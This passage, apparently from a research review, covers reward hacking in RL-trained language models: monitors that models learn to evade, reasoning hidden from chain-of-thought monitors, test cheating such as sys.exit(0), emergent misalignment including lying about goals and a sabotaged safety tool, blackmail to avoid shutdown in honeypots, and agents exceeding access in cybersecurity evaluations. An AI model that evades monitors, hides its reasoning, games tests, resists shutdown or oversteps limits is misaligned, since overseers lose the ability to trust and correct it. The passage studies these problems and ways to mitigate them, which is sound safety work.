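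The kind of mistake a monitor makes also matters. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the wrong label at random 10% or 30% of the time. These matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. A model can't learn a pattern from random mistakes, but a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of hack repeatedly, and training reinforces whatever gets through. The model learned which hacks got through from its rewards, without inspecting the monitor, so hiding a monitor has the same limit as hiding a test suite that keeps checking the same requirements.

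In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in the *Countdown-Code* environment with a monitor that recognised only one of three kinds of hack. A penalty eliminated that kind, but the model then used another kind in about 26% of its attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking.

Jiang and colleagues saw a monitor fail in a similar way. When they based the penalty on a simple text classifier, it stopped detecting most of the shortcuts, and cheating rose to 46% of passing solutions in training. A second monitor, which read internal activations and was not used in the reward, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. Developers can detect this kind of failure by keeping one monitor out of training, as they do with held-out tests.

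### Penalising suspicious reasoning

If rewarding honest answers can still reinforce a habit of thinking about hacks, a developer could also penalise the thinking. Azarbal acknowledged that her results from the perfect-labels experiment seemed to imply this remedy, but called it "the forbidden technique".

Her caution reflects a result that OpenAI published in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained an agent on coding tasks where it could cheat by editing the tests, despite instructions not to. To earn reward, the agent had to pass the tests without triggering a monitor that read its chain of thought. This helped at first, and even late in training the agent cheated less and produced more genuine solutions than one trained without the monitor. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and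 by then its reasoning rarely revealed the cheating, so the monitor caught almost none of it.

Baker and colleagues could see this only because their tasks included a form of cheating they could detect independently. A developer without such a check would see suspicious reasoning disappear and might conclude that the agent had become honest. The researchers suggest that developers accept some loss of performance and avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, so that it stays useful for monitoring.

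Their monitor read only the reasoning, which made it easier to fool than one that also saw the agent's actions. Later work by Wong and colleagues suggests the problem is broader, since they trained models that wrote no chain of thought and still learned to get hacks past monitors that examined the models' answers. Interventions that gave the model more information about the monitor's verdicts suppressed hacking better, but the model also learned to evade the monitor more often.

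### Using a monitor without rewarding evasion

Ward and colleagues tried to use the monitor's information without giving the model an incentive to fool it. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new parameters to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the monitor flags an attempt as a hack, the update changes only the set that the researchers delete after training. Other attempts update both sets. The monitor never lowers the reward, so an attempt gains no reward by avoiding a flag.

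In the *Countdown-Code* experiment, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of attempts while it still had the removable parameters. Once Ward and colleagues deleted those parameters, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the task that the model could not hack, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Hacks that the monitor couldn't recognise did not become more common than at the start.

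These results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters on short tasks. The method relied on a second set of training tasks that the model could not hack. Without the monitor's sorting, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts after the deletion. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained the larger Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions that included hacks. After they deleted the removable parameters, the model never hacked, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions.

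## Changing what a model learns from rewarded cheating: Anthropic's coding experiments

Penalties, screening and GRAFT all depend on a monitor that can recognise at least some hacks. Hacks the monitor misses can still earn reward, and a model may learn more from them than how to cheat on tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became deceptive in situations unrelated to passing tests. The researchers then tried to change what the model learned from its rewards.

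### From cheating on tests to sabotage

The researchers wanted the model to find the hacks, so they told it about them. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a partial replication with an open-weight model, describes two ways of doing this. One was to put hints in the system prompt, and the other was to train the model on synthetic documents. Only 1% of these documents described reward hacking, because other mixtures made the model somewhat misaligned before it had cheated.

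The model then went through reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that, besides learning to cheat, the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to be aligned. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then lied that it wanted to help people. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

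The experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to use such hacks. Because the researchers supplied the hints, it doesn't measure how often a model would discover the hacks unaided.

Jose and Stastny found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hinted at two hacks. To measure misalignment, they adapted two of Anthropic's scenarios. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In the other, it can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. They averaged the results with eight scores from an automated auditor to get a number between 0 and 1. Misalignment rose as the hacking began, and models that learned to hack ended with averages of 0.25 to 0.36. Misalignment did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned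 to hack.

### Good behaviour in chat, misalignment in code

Anthropic tried to fix the model's misalignment with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on people's preferences. According to The Decoder, the model then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned on programming tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have missed the remaining misalignment.

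The same model behaved differently on different kinds of task, so the safety training had changed its behaviour in one context without removing the tendency everywhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a similar split on a smaller scale in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it general questions. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22%. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task.

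These results are limited evidence about hidden graders, because Anthropic didn't compare hidden tests with visible ones. A model can also behave differently in chat and in code without thinking about a grader in either. It may have learned good behaviour only where the safety training took place. To test whether beliefs about the grader cause the difference, a researcher would have to change those beliefs, as in the grader-gap experiments.

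The comparison does suggest how a developer could misjudge the effect of hiding tests. If a model trained with hidden tests behaves well on other tasks with hidden tests, it may have learned to behave well only when tests are hidden.

### Closing the loopholes

Anthropic found three remedies effective: preventing the hacks, making the safety training more diverse, and using inoculation prompting. If the hacks are prevented, the model never learns to hack. Jose and Stastny tested this by training models on a version of their environment with every loophole patched. These models were less misaligned than the ones that had learned to hack.

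Hiding the tests would have stopped the model from copying expected answers into its code, but that was only one of two loopholes in the original environment. The other was to call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program with a success code before any test has checked anything. This works just as well on tests the model has never seen, as long as the grader counts that code as a pass.

Large training runs have many more loopholes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during its training run, even though the developers had audited the environments before it began. One public collection of coding tasks returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. In the date example, an agent that couldn't read the test could still learn what to handle next from a name such as `test_rejects_31_april`. Another collection exposed the original fix through the project's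 history, and a third included problems that no honest agent could be expected to solve because they had no task description.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more systematic search. A "hack agent" looked for leaks and weaknesses in the prepared environments, and the developers repaired what it found and ran it again until it could no longer find a successful exploit. The search is limited by the hack agent's skill, so a model that improves during training may find exploits that the agent missed.

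### Safety training beyond chat

The split between chat and code suggests giving the model safety training in more kinds of situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of those models' safety training environments had been conversations without tools, but in the blackmail scenarios the model acted on its own with access to email.

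The researchers took existing safety conversations, added tool definitions and made the system prompts more varied. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools didn't help answer them. Adding these environments to the training mix still made the model improve faster on honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. The effect was small but statistically significant. Part of the original problem may have been that the model didn't apply what it had learned in conversation to situations where it had tools.

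Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from gaps in safety training rather than from rewards for bad behaviour elsewhere. In the November experiment, rewarded cheating caused the misbehaviour. Either cause could produce a model that misbehaves only when it has tools, but more varied safety training is better suited to fixing gaps in safety training than to countering the effects of rewarded cheating.

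Concealed grading does not fill such gaps, because it changes what the agent knows about the checks on a task but not which situations the agent meets during training. An agent that has practised only on software projects with hidden tests has had no practice deciding whether to read a colleague's private email.

### Giving permission to cheat

With inoculation prompting, the developer accepts that some hacks will earn reward during training, and tells the model that hacking is permitted or even asks it to hack. The developer removes that instruction once the model is in use.

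Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this with Qwen-2-7B, a small open-weight model. They fine-tuned it on programming answers that just returned the value expected by the one test in the prompt. Some versions of the training prompts, called inoculation prompts, asked for code that would pass this test and fail on other inputs. When later prompted without that request, the models trained this way hacked less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model did better than before training, although every example it had learned from was a hack. It had probably still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

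Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning by adding a system prompt that described reward hacking as allowed. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this reduced misalignment by 75–90%. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the technique in training Claude, as a safeguard against hacks it fails to detect. In Jose and Stastny's replication, one prompt included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such prompts learned to hack, but were about as well aligned as models that never learned to hack.

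The technique doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Wong and colleagues found only modest, variable protection against hacking itself.

### Why permission helps and warnings can hurt

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose that a model would produce a hack with probability $p$ under the prompt it is training on. When it learns to imitate a hack, the push on its log odds of hacking is proportional to

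$$1-p.$$

If the model would hack 5% of the time under an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.95. If a prompt that permits hacking raises that rate to 90%, the push falls to 0.10. The model then needs to change much less to fit the example, because the prompt already makes the hack likely.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with two harmless habits, training GPT-4.1 on answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the model always spoke Spanish, it later answered in English but often still in capitals. The meaning of the prompt mattered. For example, a prompt that relied on an invented fact worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions did much worse than requests to hack, so a difference between the training and test prompts can't by itself explain the effect.

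The reinforcement learning results need a further explanation, because the inoculated models in Jose and Stastny's experiment hacked without becoming broadly misaligned. Anthropic's theory, as The Decoder describes it, is that permission to hack stops the model from associating hacking with other bad behaviour. A model that cheats when it believes cheating is forbidden may learn that it is the kind of assistant that deceives people. Cheating that is allowed is much weaker evidence of how the assistant behaves elsewhere.

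This would also explain why, in Anthropic's experiment, prompts that strictly warned the model not to hack led to far more misalignment than prompts that encouraged hacking. The warnings didn't change the reward, so an attempt that hacked anyway could still score well. Training would then reinforce disobedience along with the hack. A developer who hides the tests, forbids cheating and leaves one loophole open could also end up reinforcing both.

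Concealed grading can reduce the number of hacks that earn reward, but it doesn't affect what the model learns from those that still do. Inoculation addresses that part of the problem.

### What happens when the permission is gone

One objection to inoculation is that it allows the hacking to continue. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models trained with an inoculation prompt exploited the loophole in nearly every attempt. Hacking almost disappeared when the researchers removed the prompt. But Tan and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code kept doing so without the inoculation prompt, even though they no longer showed much misalignment elsewhere.

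The prompts in these experiments were aimed at different things, which may account for the difference.

| Experiment | What the training prompt described | Behaviour without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | Passing the test | Almost no hacking |
| Wichers and colleagues | Code that passes only the given test | Less hacking, more correct solutions |
| Tan and colleagues | A malicious assistant | Little broad misalignment, but still insecure code |

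Inoculation seems to suppress mainly what the prompt describes, so, as Wichers and colleagues acknowledge, a developer has to know about a behaviour in advance to inoculate against it. They also found that the exact wording mattered. In an experiment on flattery, telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

Even if the hacking stops after training, it makes the training less effective. An attempt that exits before the tests run earns its reward without solving anything, so the update does little to improve the model's programming. Well-designed hidden tests can keep the reward tied to working code, which inoculation can't do.

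The suppressed behaviour can also return. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt brought back broad misalignment. Harmless prompts of a similar form and prompts with the opposite meaning sometimes did too. The effect was weaker but still present when models had learned from their own outputs or from examples with reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activations under different prompts. Prompts brought back more of the behaviour when their activations were closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted their effect better than similarity in wording did.

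For a coding agent, the risky prompts may be ordinary. A user's request to "just get the tests to pass" resembles some inoculation prompts. Wichers and colleagues saw a related problem in one of their models, Qwen 2.5, which hacked more readily on request after inoculation than after ordinary training on the same hacks.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

A model can't learn from a test result why one solution is better than another, as with the three programs in the date example. Kutasov and colleagues tried to supply the reasons separately, and measured the results with the blackmail scenario and two other honeypots.

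Anthropic's researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, keeping only responses in which the model had resisted temptation. This reduced misalignment from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses under a system prompt that encouraged openness and respect for rules, and removed that prompt before training. In these responses, the model discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on the new responses reduced misalignment much more, although the model's actions in them were only as good as before.

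| Training data | Amount of text | Misalignment on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Model resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Model resists and explains its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Model advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice in the last row came from ordinary conversations in which the user, not the model, faced the ethical choice. Training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had reviewed and rewritten each response using its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, misalignment was 19%.

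Training on situations like the test also generalised less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on situations like the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although neither was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the researchers don't believe these methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

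In their main experiment, Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, then rewarded it for hacking. Before the rewards began, the model seemed to have accepted the idea, since it described reward hacking favourably and defended that view in debate. Yet after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55. By contrast, stating the same idea in the prompt during training had prevented misalignment in the original model. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from later rewards.

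The documents did work when they linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions. Models that learned to hack also adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad assistant. They consider *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, May 2026) an example of the easier task. It used documents to steer how a model generalised from later training, but between traits the model had not previously connected.

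Researchers disagree about whether such lessons survive later training. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of similar alignment training often disappeared after further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their training persisted, but the reinforcement learning in that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. A harder test would reward the model for breaking the principles it had just learned, as an exploitable coding environment does.

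Hidden tests can make it harder for a model to earn reward by ignoring such principles, but they can't teach the principles. An agent that fails a hidden test learns that its attempt scored badly without learning that the user wanted a program that works for every date.

### Rewarding an agent for stopping

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic found what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing with its task. Milder forms had appeared in training, where a classifier flagged about 2–3% of episodes for Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model excused the violation on the grounds that the tests wouldn't check for it. Hiding the tests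 doesn't prevent a model from using grader inference in this way to justify breaking a rule.

Biased reasoning was less common in Anthropic's newest models, and the company hypothesizes that updated training environments were responsible. Some of these environments make an ordinary task impossible and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

To test the hypothesis, Anthropic compared two continuations of the same partly trained model in simulated scenarios, scoring biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 was the worst. The average score was 5.2 when the two diverged. It fell to 2.8 in the continuation with more alignment environments and to 4.1 in the other, the finished Mythos 5. The finished model's training had also begun to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions, so the environments may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic found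 no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

Hidden tests can't teach an agent to stop and report that a task is impossible. An agent that does so fails the tests, just like one that writes nonsense, and only a hack can pass. The developer has to reward the honest report directly.

Anthropic had early versions of these environments when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out of the final version, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers that a mistake. Its evaluations at the time showed only a small decline in alignment, within the usual variation between training runs. The company admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. Those audits never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.
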